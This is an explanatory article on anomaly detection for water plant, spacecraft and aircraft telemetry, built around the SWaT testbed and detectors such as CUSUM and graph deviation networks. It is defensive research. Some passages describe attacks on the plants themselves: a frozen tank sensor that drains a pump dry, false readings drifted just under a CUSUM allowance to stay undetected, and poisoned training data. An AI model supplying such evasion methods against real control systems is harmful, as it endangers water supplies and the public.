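# Anomaly detection in the telemetry of water plants, spacecraft and aircraft

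## Telemetry, control systems and how an anomaly detector works

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and status values that a machine or plant sends to the people who monitor it. Anomaly detection is the automatic search of that stream for abnormal behaviour that operators would want to know about, such as a failing sensor or an intruder switching the pumps. Water treatment plants, satellites and airliners all produce more telemetry than anyone could read, so operators have long relied on software that compares each value with a fixed limit. Machine-learning detectors build a model of normal operation from past recordings and raise an alarm when new readings fit it badly.

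A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing is wrong, and operators who see enough of them will learn to ignore the screen. A missed detection is a fault or attack that the detector doesn't flag, or flags too late for operators to act on.

### A water tank and its control loop

An industrial control system is the set of computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process. Its basic unit is the control loop. As the US standards institute NIST describes it in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a sensor measures a physical property, a controller calculates a command from the measurement and a target value, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out the command.

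In a water treatment plant, a motorised valve lets water into a tank, and a pump sends it on to the next stage of treatment. A level sensor measures the height of the water, and flow meters measure how much enters and leaves. A programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small industrial computer, reads the sensors and switches the valve and the pump. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) describes such a tank at SWaT, a small working treatment plant in Singapore built for security experiments. The tank has low and high marks, with an emergency mark beyond each. The PLC opens the valve when the water falls to the low mark and closes it when the water reaches the high mark. It starts the pump when the next tank downstream runs low and stops it when that tank is full.

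Operators follow all this on a display, the human-machine interface (HMI), where they can also change the targets. A data archive called a historian stores the readings. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) released to other researchers an eleven-day recording from the SWaT historian, which stored one row of 51 values every second. Each column of such a record is a channel, which tracks one sensor, actuator or status value over time. The single tank has five channels: level, inflow, outflow, valve state and pump state.

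### The same kind of record from satellites and aircraft

A satellite's record is laid out like the tank's but has many more columns. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) describes up to thousands of channels per satellite over years of operation. The channels include temperatures and other physical measurements, counters, status flags and the commands that controllers send from the ground. The record is also messier than the tank's, because channels report at different and changing rates, and gaps appear when a satellite is idle or communication fails.

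Aircraft have carried recorders for decades. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane Flight Recorder Specifications* (2012) list more than 80 numbered parameters and set how often the recorder must sample them: altitude once a second, vertical acceleration eight times a second, and the selected barometric setting once every 64 seconds. Some parameters are measurements and others are on/off states, such as whether the autopilot is engaged. Airlines mostly use a second device, the quick access recorder, which stores thousands of parameters, according to *A Constant-Gain Equation-Error Framework for Airliner Aerodynamic Monitoring Using QAR Data* (2025). The main difference from a water plant is timing. In the typical system described in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), programs on the ground replay the recording after the flight, so an alarm can help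 only later crews.

### Faults, attacks and rare nominal events

If the PLC opens the inlet valve and the level does not rise, something is wrong with the controller, the valve or the sensor. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, point out that the readings alone may not be enough to tell whether the cause is a broken device or an attack. The cause still matters for the design of the detector. Engineers have studied fault detection for more than four decades, but for equipment that fails by accident, whereas an attacker can deliberately choose readings that pass the checks. Urbina and colleagues recount the standard example from electricity grids, where researchers constructed false measurements that passed the grid's own bad-data test.

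Some departures from normal are harmless. Kotowski and colleagues use the term rare nominal event for a change in telemetry that is unusual but expected or planned, such as a commanded manoeuvre or a calibration. Their clearest example is a reset, which is a rare nominal event if an operator commanded it and an anomaly if the equipment reset unprompted. The two can leave nearly the same trace in the measurements, but they differ in the command record. For the tank, an annual draining for cleaning would be a rare nominal event. A detector that has had no earlier example of such an event will very likely flag it.

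### Fixed limits and what they miss

The oldest form of detection is the limit check, which raises an alarm if the level falls below one mark or rises above another. It was still the most widely used method in aerospace in 2018, according to *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, a paper published that year by Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They say the method has lasted because it takes almost no computation, applies to nearly any channel, and makes sense to the engineer who gets the alarm. Airlines use a related method called exceedance detection, which the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* defines as a search for deviations from flight manual limits and standard operating procedures.

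Hundman and colleagues sort anomalies into point, contextual and collective anomalies. Limit checks are good at catching only point anomalies, which are single values far from all the usual ones, such as a water level above the rim of the tank. A contextual anomaly is a value that would be ordinary at another time. For example, 600 mm is a normal water level, but not if it was 750 mm one second earlier. A collective anomaly is an abnormal sequence of values that are each ordinary. *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020) adds that even when fixed limits catch a spacecraft fault, they often catch it later than possible.

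Adepu and Mathur give an example of a collective anomaly. The valve is shut and the next tank is slowly emptying when an attacker freezes the reported level of the first tank at 790 mm. When the next tank runs low, the PLC starts the pump and the first tank begins to drain, but the PLC still receives a reading of 790 mm, so it doesn't open the valve. At about 150 mm there is too little water left to pump. The pump becomes noisy, the flow drops to zero, and without a mechanical cut-off the pump may overheat. A limit on the level channel could not have tripped, because the reported level never changed.

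### From reading to alarm

A detector that could catch the frozen sensor needs some idea of what the level ought to be. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, write the process as a short chain of formulas, which in simplified form run:

predicted value: ŷ_t = F(recent readings)

residual: r_t = y_t − ŷ_t

score: s_t = g(residuals up to time t)

alarm if s_t > threshold

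F is the model of normal behaviour, which the designers fit to recordings of normal operation before the detector goes into service. The residual is the difference between the model's prediction and the sensor reading. The scoring rule g turns one or more residuals into a single anomaly score, which is higher when behaviour looks less normal.

Suppose the tank has a floor of 2 square metres and the pump removes 2 litres a second. With the valve shut, the water level should fall by 1 mm every second. If the last reading was 790 mm, the model predicts 789 mm. The frozen sensor reports 790 mm again, so the residual is 1 mm.

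Whether 1 mm is a lot depends on how much the residual varies in normal operation. Shi and colleagues therefore scale residuals by their usual spread and by how they usually move together across channels, so that a small error in a very steady channel can outweigh a large one in a noisy channel. The threshold also comes from data. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026), for instance, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues set it at the 99.9th percentile of the scores on telemetry held back for this purpose, so that about one in a thousand of those readings lay above it.

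### Ways to model normal behaviour

Forecasting models predict the next reading from the previous ones. The simplest is autoregression, a weighted sum of the last few values. Hundman and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward from one time step to the next, and gave it the commands sent to the spacecraft as well as the channel's own past. In the tank example, a forecaster that receives only the level will predict another identical reading after a few identical ones, so the frozen sensor will look normal. If the forecaster also receives the pump state, it predicts a falling level, and the frozen reading leaves a residual. Urbina and colleagues also found in their experiments that models of how a system responds to commands outperformed models of the measurements alone.

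Reconstruction models compress a set of readings to a few numbers, then rebuild the readings approximately from those numbers. Principal component analysis does this with linear relations, keeping the few directions in which the channels normally vary together and discarding the rest. An autoencoder uses a neural network with a narrow middle layer, which can also capture nonlinear relations. The residual is the reconstruction error. In normal operation the tank has only a few patterns, chiefly filling, draining and standing still, and the model can compress a minute of any of them with little loss. A minute in which the pump runs, the valve is shut and the level stays flat fits none of these patterns, so the model rebuilds it poorly and the residual is large.

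Isolation and density methods measure how unusual a reading is among all the others, without making a prediction. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen channels. An unusual reading is separated from the rest after a few splits, and the fewer the splits, the higher its score. The elliptic envelope, one of the methods Nguyen and colleagues tested, treats normal readings as one bell-shaped cloud and measures the distance from its centre, allowing for correlations between channels. Another, ECOD, ranks each value within its own channel and adds up how extreme the values are. ECOD would work poorly for the tank because a level of 790 mm and a running pump are each common, and scoring the channels separately ignores their combination. The elliptic envelope can account for the combination if the engineer adds the change in level as a channel, but a tank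 that alternates between filling and draining produces two clouds where the method assumes one.

The last approach writes the physics down. For a tank with straight sides, conservation of mass gives

A × (change in level) = (inflow − outflow) × (time elapsed)

where A is the floor area. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, use this equation together with rules about equipment: a running pump passes roughly its nominal flow and a stopped pump passes none. Engineers call such relations invariants, because they should hold at all times in normal operation or at all times in a given state. Adepu and Mathur derived theirs from the plant's design and put the checks inside the PLCs. Software can also mine invariants from recordings of normal operation. *SoK* (2023), a survey of industrial intrusion detection research, gives the example of a rule that whenever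 the inlet valve is open the level is below the maximum. The mining needs no examples of attacks.

An alarm from an invariant is easy to explain because a specific rule was broken. But invariants can be too crude. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) treats a running pump with a static level as a sign of trouble, which would catch the frozen sensor. It would also flag a healthy tank whose valve lets in water as fast as the pump removes it, which the mass balance handles correctly. Limited coverage is a larger problem. A mass balance works only where the plant has flow meters, and pumps and valves can briefly break the rules while they switch. Nijsse and colleagues detected 12 of the 35 attacks in the SWaT recording with five mined invariants, and 20 with nine.

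### Training with and without labels

In supervised training, the model learns from past recordings in which someone has marked each anomaly, so that it can tell marked stretches from the rest. Unsupervised training uses no marks. Many detectors for industrial plants fall between the two because their designers train them only on periods believed to be normal. Some authors call this semi-supervised training, and others call it unsupervised.

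Nguyen and colleagues compared three supervised neural networks with two unsupervised statistical methods on European satellite telemetry. The supervised networks performed better overall, but the statistical methods needed far less computing. The usual obstacle to supervised learning is a lack of labels. A satellite may fly for years with few anomalies, and Nijsse and colleagues observe that a single water plant has almost no labelled recordings of attacks. A supervised model is also poorly equipped to detect a fault unlike anything in its training data, as a new attack may well be. *Ti-iLSTM* addresses the shortage by labelling data with simple rules about pumps, valves and frozen sensors, but the network then learns to recognise what the rules already describe. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive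 EVT Thresholding*, use no labels. Their detector retrains every month on the telemetry so far and begins making predictions in a satellite's second month of operation.

If an attack or a slow fault is already present in the supposedly normal training data, the model learns it as normal. Nijsse and colleagues study an attacker who deliberately adds recordings of an attack to the training data, so that the trained detector reproduces the attack with little error and raises no alarm when it occurs.

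### Adding up small deviations

The frozen level sensor leaves a residual of about 1 mm a second. A test on single readings may never catch it, because ordinary disturbances can produce larger residuals, but this one stands out because it persists. Urbina and colleagues call a test stateless if it uses only the current residual and stateful if it keeps a running history. The stateful tests did better in their experiments.

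The best-known stateful test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It starts at S_0 = 0 and updates with every reading:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + |r_t| − d)

The allowance d is a constant slightly larger than the average size of the residual in normal operation. Subtracting d therefore normally outweighs adding the residuals, and the sum S_t keeps falling back to zero. When residuals stay above d, S_t grows. An alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a threshold, and the sum then restarts from zero.

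The tank example uses d = 0.5 mm, a threshold of 2 mm, and invented but plausible residuals. In second 2, a flow meter briefly gives a wrong reading. From second 6, the level sensor is stuck at one reading while the pump drains the tank.

| Second | Condition | Size of residual (mm) | S (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | flow meter misreads | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | normal | 0.2 | 0.6 |
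| 4 | normal | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | normal | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 6 | level frozen | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 7 | level frozen | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | level frozen | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | level frozen | 1.2 | 2.2 (alarm) |

A stateless test would need a threshold above 1.4 mm to avoid a false alarm on the harmless misreading, and would then miss the frozen sensor. The cumulative sum triggers no alarm on the misreading but does trigger one on the fourth frozen reading, when the tank has lost about 4 mm. At this rate, the water would take more than ten minutes to fall from 790 mm to 150 mm, the level at which the pump in Adepu and Mathur's example ran short of water.

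An attacker who knows the allowance d can exploit it by letting the false reading drift from the true level by just under 0.5 mm a second. The sum stays at zero, and after ten minutes the reported level is wrong by almost 300 mm. A count of detected attacks is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector handles an attacker who adapts to it. Urbina and colleagues propose to judge a detector by how much harm an attacker could do without setting it off, at a given rate of false alarms.

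### Precision, recall and the F-scores

Precision and recall measure how well a detector performs. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real anomalies that it detects.

Precision = correct alarms / all alarms

Recall = anomalies detected / all anomalies

Either is easy to push up alone. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only the single most blatant fault of the decade has perfect precision. Researchers therefore combine them in an F-score:

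F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

F1 weights precision and recall equally, while F0.5 gives precision more weight. Imagine a plant with ten faults in a year. One detector raises 20 alarms and catches eight of the faults, for a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8. Another raises five alarms and catches four faults, for a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. Both have an F1 of 0.53, but the second has an F0.5 of 0.67 and the first only 0.44, even though the second misses six of the ten faults. Nguyen and colleagues defend favoring precision for spacecraft because every false alarm uses up engineers' time. That preference would be harder to defend where one missed fault can wreck a pump or poison a town's water.

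Different combinations of precision and recall can also produce the same F-score. The detector of Alcarria and colleagues reached an F0.5 of 0.70 on each of two European missions. That score could come from a precision and recall of 0.70 each, or from a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.47.

A detector's score also depends on how anomalies are counted. Point-wise scoring counts every time step separately, so an attack that lasts an hour weighs sixty times as much as one that lasts a minute. Event-wise scoring counts each anomaly once, and Nguyen and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it overlaps the anomaly at all. A hybrid called point adjustment counts every time step of an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. This method inflated many published results.

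### What one reading a second does to a false-alarm rate

A detector that checks one reading a second, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading, flags an average of about 86 of the 86,400 readings in a day when nothing is wrong, or one every 17 minutes. Some of these flags will fall next to each other and reach the operator as a single alarm. But industry guidance limits how many alarms a control room should give one person, and all of these come from a single detector.

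Precision is also low. Suppose the plant suffers one attack a year, lasting ten minutes, and the detector flags every second of it. That makes 600 correct flags and roughly 31,500 false ones, a precision of about 2%. Precision is this low because attacks are rare (they have a low base rate), and improving recall can't fix that. To get down to one false flag a week, the false-positive rate per reading would have to be below two in a million.

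Monitoring more channels produces more false flags. If each of a thousand channels had its own detector with the same 0.1% rate, false flags would arrive on average once a second. Kotowski and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in their benchmark, where one detector's precision fell sharply when they trained it on all the channels they wanted to monitor instead of a small subset.

All of these figures depend on normal behaviour staying as it was during training. Shi and colleagues tested this with five detectors on the SWaT recording. They set a threshold that 1% of the normal training readings exceeded and applied it to normal readings from later in the recording. With a detector based on automatically derived process models, 1.3% of the later readings exceeded the threshold. With the other four, between 78% and 80% did. The plant was not under attack, but it no longer ran quite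 as it had in training, and an operator using any of those four would have had an alarm most of the time. Retraining on recent data may help, but the detector can then learn a long attack as normal. Across fifteen combinations of detector and dataset, always updating the reference for normal behaviour did barely better on average than never updating it.

### Higher thresholds and longer waits

The simplest way to cut false alarms is to raise the threshold. If the tank's residuals followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3.3 standard deviations would give the 86 false flags a day, and a threshold of five would give about one every twenty days. If a fault shifts the residual by three standard deviations, the lower threshold flags more than a third of the faulty readings, and the first flag comes after about three seconds on average. The higher threshold flags about 2%, after an average wait of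 44 seconds, so it will usually miss a fault that lasts ten seconds. Real residuals don't follow a bell curve so neatly. Hundman and colleagues warn that methods that assume one often run into trouble, so the true number of false alarms at a high threshold usually has to be measured.

The other way is to wait for confirmation. If the detector must flag three readings in a row before it raises an alarm, and each normal reading has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, false alarms occur about once in thirty years. In practice, false flags are not independent. A pump that starts a little slowly disturbs several readings in succession, and three flags in a row are then not much rarer than one. Waiting also delays the detection of real faults. If the detector flags half of the faulty readings, a single flag takes two seconds on average and three in a row take fourteen.

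The threshold of the cumulative sum involves the same trade-off. If it were 4 mm instead of 2 mm, and the residuals were similar, the alarm for the frozen sensor would come after about eight readings instead of four. Designers usually choose the threshold by running many simulations, according to *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), because a low one causes frequent false alarms and a high one lets attacks through. How long a detector can wait depends on the machine. The tank loses 44 mm in 44 seconds, which still leaves the operator ten minutes to open a valve, but an aircraft close to the ground may have less than ten seconds.

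## The SWaT water treatment testbed in Singapore

Adepu and Mathur's tank is the first stage of SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. iTrust, the university's cybersecurity research centre, has released several recordings of the plant. The oldest covers eleven days beginning on 22 December 2015. It is still the most studied, according to *DKD-KAN* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection, so much of the evidence on detectors for water plants comes from it.

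### The plant and its recording

SWaT produces about five gallons (19 litres) of filtered water a minute. Stage 1 collects raw water in a tank. Stage 2 measures the water's quality and adds chemicals where needed. Stage 3 pushes the water through ultrafiltration membranes, and in stage 4 ultraviolet lamps destroy any remaining chlorine. Stage 5 removes dissolved impurities by reverse osmosis, which uses a much finer membrane. Stage 6 stores the filtered water and sends some back to wash the membranes in stage 3. Each stage has its own PLC, but the stages depend on each other. If the pump in stage 1 stops, the tank in stage 3 soon stops receiving water.

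About half of the 51 channels are sensors for level, flow, pressure and water chemistry. The rest are valves, pumps and the ultraviolet lamps. The team started recording with every tank empty, and the plant took five to six hours to settle into its normal cycle, so researchers often discard the opening hours. The usual description of the dataset, seven days of normal operation followed by four days with attacks, is approximate. The attack file has 449,919 rows at one row a second, which is 5.2 days. Of those rows, 54,621 are labelled as attacks, which is about 12%, or 15 hours.

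Sources disagree on the number of attacks. Goh and colleagues count 36, of which 26 hit a single sensor or actuator and ten hit several points or stages. iTrust's web page for the dataset, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, gives 41. Neither source explains the difference, but the longer list most likely includes a few attempts that had no physical effect on the plant. Nijsse and colleagues count 35 in the same recording, so a count of detected attacks means little without the list of attacks it was measured against.

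Goh and colleagues graph one attack that began at 6:30 pm on 29 December and was meant to make the raw water tank overflow. The attackers switched off the pump that empties the tank and fixed the reported level at 700 mm. This was below the level at which the PLC closes the inlet valve, so water could keep coming in and none could leave. While the valve was open, the readings were inconsistent, because the flow meter showed water entering and the pump was off, but the level didn't rise. The attack lasted 12 minutes, but it disrupted the tank's usual cycle of filling and draining, and the readings took nearly two hours to settle.

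### WADI and HAI

iTrust also runs WADI (Water Distribution), a testbed with three stages. The first stores raw water and doses it with chemicals, the second supplies consumer tanks from elevated reservoirs according to a preset pattern of demand, and the third returns surplus water to the start. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, describe its recording as 127 channels over 14 normal days and two days with attacks. Attacks take up about 6% of those last two days, half the share in SWaT.

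HAI is a hardware-in-the-loop testbed from the Korean research institute ETRI, in which real control equipment works together with a computer simulation. It covers a boiler, a turbine and a water treatment process. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) used a version with 59 channels, while Shi and colleagues used one with 79. Only about 2% of the readings in the 79-channel version's test data fell within attacks.

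### The graph deviation network

Whether a sensor reading is normal depends on what the pumps and valves are doing. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that in SWaT's first stage, each combination of valve and pump states has its own typical pattern of sensor readings. An engineer can write down such relations for a single tank, but doing so for a whole plant takes much longer. In *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, Deng and Hooi (2021) introduced the graph deviation network (GDN), which learns these relations from recordings of normal operation and has become a common baseline.

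GDN gives every channel an embedding, a list of numbers (64 for SWaT) that represents how the channel behaves. The numbers start random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the model, so that channels that behave alike end up with similar lists. Sorting the channels by type would miss some similarities, because the level sensors of two tanks may behave alike, but so may a level sensor and a quality sensor in the same tank.

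The embeddings determine which channels the model treats as related. For channels i and j, with embeddings v_i and v_j, it computes

similarity(i, j) = (v_i · v_j) / (|v_i| × |v_j|)

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Each channel keeps the 15 most similar others as its neighbours, or 30 on WADI. This makes a graph, with channels as nodes and links from each channel to the ones it helps to predict. The links need not be mutual.

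Deng and Hooi reduce the recordings to one reading every ten seconds. The network forecasts each new reading from the previous five, or 50 seconds of history. For every channel it first combines the channel's own recent readings with those of its neighbours:

z_i = ReLU(α_ii W x_i + Σ_j α_ij W x_j)

Here x_i holds the last five readings of channel i, W is a matrix of learned weights shared by all channels, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The α are attention weights, which add up to one for each channel. The network recalculates them at every step from the embeddings and the current readings, so a neighbour's influence can change over time. The network then multiplies each z_i by the channel's embedding and passes the results through ordinary layers that output one forecast per channel. Training minimises the squared error of these forecasts on the normal days.

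GDN then normalises each error by what is usual for its channel:

a_i(t) = (error_i(t) − median_i) / IQR_i

The median and the interquartile range (IQR, the width of the middle half of the values) describe the channel's usual errors. The anomaly score of the whole plant is the largest a_i at that moment. If a level forecast is off by 3 mm, and that channel has a median error of 1 mm and an IQR of 0.5 mm, its score is (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4. If every other channel scores below 1, the plant's score is still 4, whereas an average over 51 channels would have hidden the one bad sensor. However, a single unstable channel can set off the alarm for the whole plant. A moving average smooths out brief spikes, and the threshold is the highest smoothed score on normal data held back for validation.

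On SWaT this gave a precision of 0.99, a recall of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.81. On WADI precision was nearly as high, but recall was only 0.40 and F1 0.57. Deng and Hooi also removed parts of the design to see which mattered. Without attention, so that all neighbours counted equally, F1 fell to 0.68 on SWaT and 0.48 on WADI. Linking every channel to every other lowered F1 less, by 0.03 on SWaT and 0.06 on WADI.

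In one WADI attack, the attackers falsified a flow meter's readings but kept them within its normal range, so no limit check on that meter would have triggered. GDN had learned that the flow rises when a certain valve opens. When the false flow rose, GDN predicted that the valve's status would change. It didn't, so the valve's channel got the highest anomaly score in the plant. The alarm was correct, but it identified the valve instead of the meter, so an operator would have had to check the valve's neighbours to find the falsified reading.

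### Results from 2026

Two detectors from 2026 score slightly higher than GDN. Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, use a digital twin, a model that runs alongside the plant and predicts its readings. Theirs is a set of linear equations fitted to the normal days. After each reading, a Kalman filter (a standard method of correcting a running estimate) pulls the model back towards the plant. The detector then compares the last 60 residuals with those of normal operation. Take a single channel whose residuals normally average zero with standard deviation σ. If the last 60 have mean m and standard deviation s, its score is

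D = ½ × [s²/σ² − 1 + m²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves, and it is zero only if m = 0 and s = σ. If σ is 1 mm and the residuals shift to an average of 1 mm, D is 0.5. If they still average zero but their standard deviation halves, D is 0.32, although no single residual is large. The full version covers all channels together, so D also rises when they stop varying together in the usual way.

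Kreso and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of attack-free readings would exceed it. They report an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.77, and an F1 of 0.615 on WADI. In one attack on SWaT's water levels, their digital twin raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds, while TranAD, a neural network that detects anomalies by reconstruction, took 88 seconds. The digital twin also needs far less computing, taking 0.12 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, compared with 75 milliseconds for TranAD.

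They give two reasons for the lower score on WADI. The recording has only 15 attack segments, and three of those change the readings by less than the normal noise, which limits the recall of any unsupervised detector. The formula also assumes that the residuals are bell-shaped, and on WADI they are not quite. The second reason can't explain much of the drop, because the four other detectors in their comparison don't use the formula and their F1 also fell by between 0.22 and 0.26 from SWaT to WADI. Deng and Hooi point instead to WADI's larger number of channels and its smaller share of attack readings. Another possible cause, which Shi and colleagues found for several detectors, is that WADI's normal behaviour changed abruptly between training and test.

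Lee and colleagues extended GDN with information from the plant's process diagrams. Their network learns one graph freely, one that links channels only within a stage, and one that links only neighbouring stages. It reached an F1 of 0.823 on SWaT and 0.649 on WADI. In one SWaT attack that kept a membrane-washing valve from opening, the version with links inside each stage made a large forecast error on a second valve that normally moves with the first, while the version without plant knowledge made a small one. But Lee and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, which requires labelled attacks, and real plants rarely have them. They also quote F1 scores of 0.73 on SWaT and 0.42 on WADI for the original GDN, much lower than those Deng and Hooi give, so the results for one detector can differ more between papers than the best detectors differ from each other.

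Apartsin and Aperstein's detector, LatAD, sorts channels into correlated groups and estimates how probable each group's current state is in normal operation. They applied no point adjustment and compared LatAD with about the simplest rule possible, which measures only how far any one channel has moved from its usual average.

| Detector | F1 on SWaT | F1 on WADI | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN (Deng and Hooi) | 0.81 | 0.57 | highest score on held-back normal data |
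| Digital twin (Kreso and colleagues) | 0.832 | 0.615 | exceeded by 1% of attack-free readings |
| GDN with plant diagrams (Lee and colleagues) | 0.823 | 0.649 | the one with the highest F1 |
| LatAD (Apartsin and Aperstein) | 0.966 | 0.692 | the one with the highest F1 |
| Single-channel rule (Apartsin and Aperstein) | 0.972 | 0.000 | the one with the highest F1 |

The simple rule did slightly better than LatAD on SWaT, but it was useless on WADI. It did well on SWaT partly because most attacks there push some channel well outside its usual range. The SWaT test was also easier than the others because its normal readings came from the end of the normal days, not from the attack days, when the plant was recovering from one attack after another.

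The same study found that reconstruction networks can miss attacks because they reproduce them too well. Apartsin and Aperstein took only the attacks that the simple rule missed and measured how often a detector scored a random attack window higher than a random normal one. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing. On WADI, LatAD reached 0.80, while two reconstruction networks scored about 0.3. In a separate check, Apartsin and Aperstein averaged pairs of normal windows from different operating states, which made combinations that the plant would hardly ever produce. An autoencoder rebuilt these even more accurately than real data.

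### What limits these scores

One attack accounts for about two-thirds of all the attack time in the SWaT recording. Goh and colleagues describe attacks lasting from a few minutes to an hour, but Shi and colleagues report that this one runs for ten hours in the labelled data. A detector that flagged all of this attack, missed every other one and raised no false alarms would have a recall of about 0.66 and an F1 of 0.79. GDN's recall was 0.68 and its F1 was 0.81. GDN may well have caught many of the shorter attacks, but we can't tell from a point-wise F1.

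Later recordings have done little to fix this. iTrust lists several, but most contain no attacks, and one from July 2019 has six attacks within an hour. The longest recent one, from December 2023, covers 105 hours of SWaT and WADI in normal operation. It could help measure how many false alarms an eight-year-old model raises, but not how many attacks it catches. Detectors have also been tested against live attackers on the running plant, which is a harder test than any recording.

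The labels follow the attackers' log, beginning when an attack was launched and ending when it stopped, regardless of its effect on the water. In the attack on the raw water tank, 12 minutes of readings are labeled as an attack, and the nearly two hours of disturbance that followed are labeled as normal. A detector that flagged the whole disturbance would do what an operator wants, but its precision for that episode would be about 10%. Some attacks also took a while to have any effect, and a detector that raises no alarm until then loses recall.

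Normal behaviour also differs between the training days and the test days. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) compared the distribution of each channel's values in the two periods. The level of the raw water tank had almost the same distribution in both, a water quality sensor in stage 4 was slightly offset, and many other channels differed greatly. This shift is why four of Shi and colleagues' five detectors flagged nearly 80% of normal SWaT readings. One of those four was GDN, for which Deng and Hooi had reported almost no false alarms on the same days. Both teams used the same type of network, but they turned its errors into scores and set the threshold differently.

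SWaT is one small plant, and WADI comes from the same institute. A model trained on SWaT learns that plant's set points, equipment and operating patterns, and would need retraining before it could be used at a city waterworks. The method might carry over, but there is little evidence that it does. Apartsin and Aperstein say that their grouping of channels needs validation on other systems because they developed it on the same three datasets for which they report results.

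### Finding out why a detector fails

It is hard to tell from a low F1 score what to repair. In an August 2026 study, Shi and colleagues separate three possible causes: the detector's model of normal behavior may be outdated, the attacks may leave too little trace in the residuals, or the rule that turns residuals into alarms may be poor. The study covers fifteen combinations of detector and dataset, using SWaT, WADI and HAI.

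For all of them they used the same measure of how unusual a set of residuals r is:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

The mean μ and covariance Σ of the residuals (Σ describes their usual spread and how they vary together) come from the normal training data. If μ and Σ still describe the plant, e averages p/2, where p is the number of residuals. To check this without attack labels, Shi and colleagues took the median of e in each hour of the test recording, then divided the median of those hourly values by p/2. They kept the old μ and Σ if the result was below 3 and tried an update if it was above 10. For GDN, the result was about 0.9 on HAI and 8,700 on SWaT.

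The check recommended keeping the old values in eight combinations, and updating lowered the AUC in all eight. It recommended updating in seven, and the AUC improved in four of them. Updating only where recommended gave an average AUC of 0.81, against 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating. On WADI, the update raised GDN's AUC from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.79, so an outdated description of normal operation explains much of GDN's poor performance there in this study. The three recommended updates that didn't help were all on SWaT, where the recent data can include the ten-hour attack, which the update then treats as normal. The method is also unproven elsewhere. In a small trial on recordings of chemical batch processes, only 5 of 17 recommended updates helped.

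TranAD provides weak evidence on SWaT. Its AUC stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 whichever version of normal Shi and colleagues used, so no choice of threshold could have made it perform well. The ten-hour attack was again partly responsible. With that attack excluded, an update raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.67.

NSIBF, by contrast, combines a neural model of the plant with a statistical filter. It ranked SWaT's attacks well, with an AUC of 0.84, but was one of the four detectors that flagged nearly 80% of normal readings. The problem was its alarm threshold, which had been set from the training days, rather than the model. Shi and colleagues replaced it with a moving threshold that only the top 1% of recent scores would exceed. False alarms fell to 3.3% of normal readings, and the detector still flagged 71% of attack readings. Even at that rate, about one in thirty normal readings triggers a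 false alarm, far more than an operator could handle.

In the same study, Shi and colleagues warn against judging a detector by how well it predicts normal operation. They added a small trainable part to GDN that cut its error on normal HAI data by 27%. The improved model was worse than the original at finding attacks when they recalculated the usual residuals for it, but slightly better when they kept the old residuals. Their own score separated attacks from normal readings on HAI better than GDN's rule did, but its false alarm rate was less reliable. With thresholds meant to give 0.5% false alarms, the new score gave 2.2% and caught 72% of attack readings, while GDN's rule gave 0.5% and caught 38%.

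### Attacks in the training data

All these detectors assume that their training data is clean. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested what happens when it contains attacks or noise. Archived data can contain attacks because someone mislabelled them, merged the wrong files or tampered with the historian. The team trained 11 detectors on normal SWaT data, then retrained them after contaminating that data in one of three ways: adding random attack readings, adding the attack readings closest to the average normal state, or putting random noise into some normal readings. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the training data. The team did not contaminate the data used to set the threshold or run the final test.

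| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 with clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
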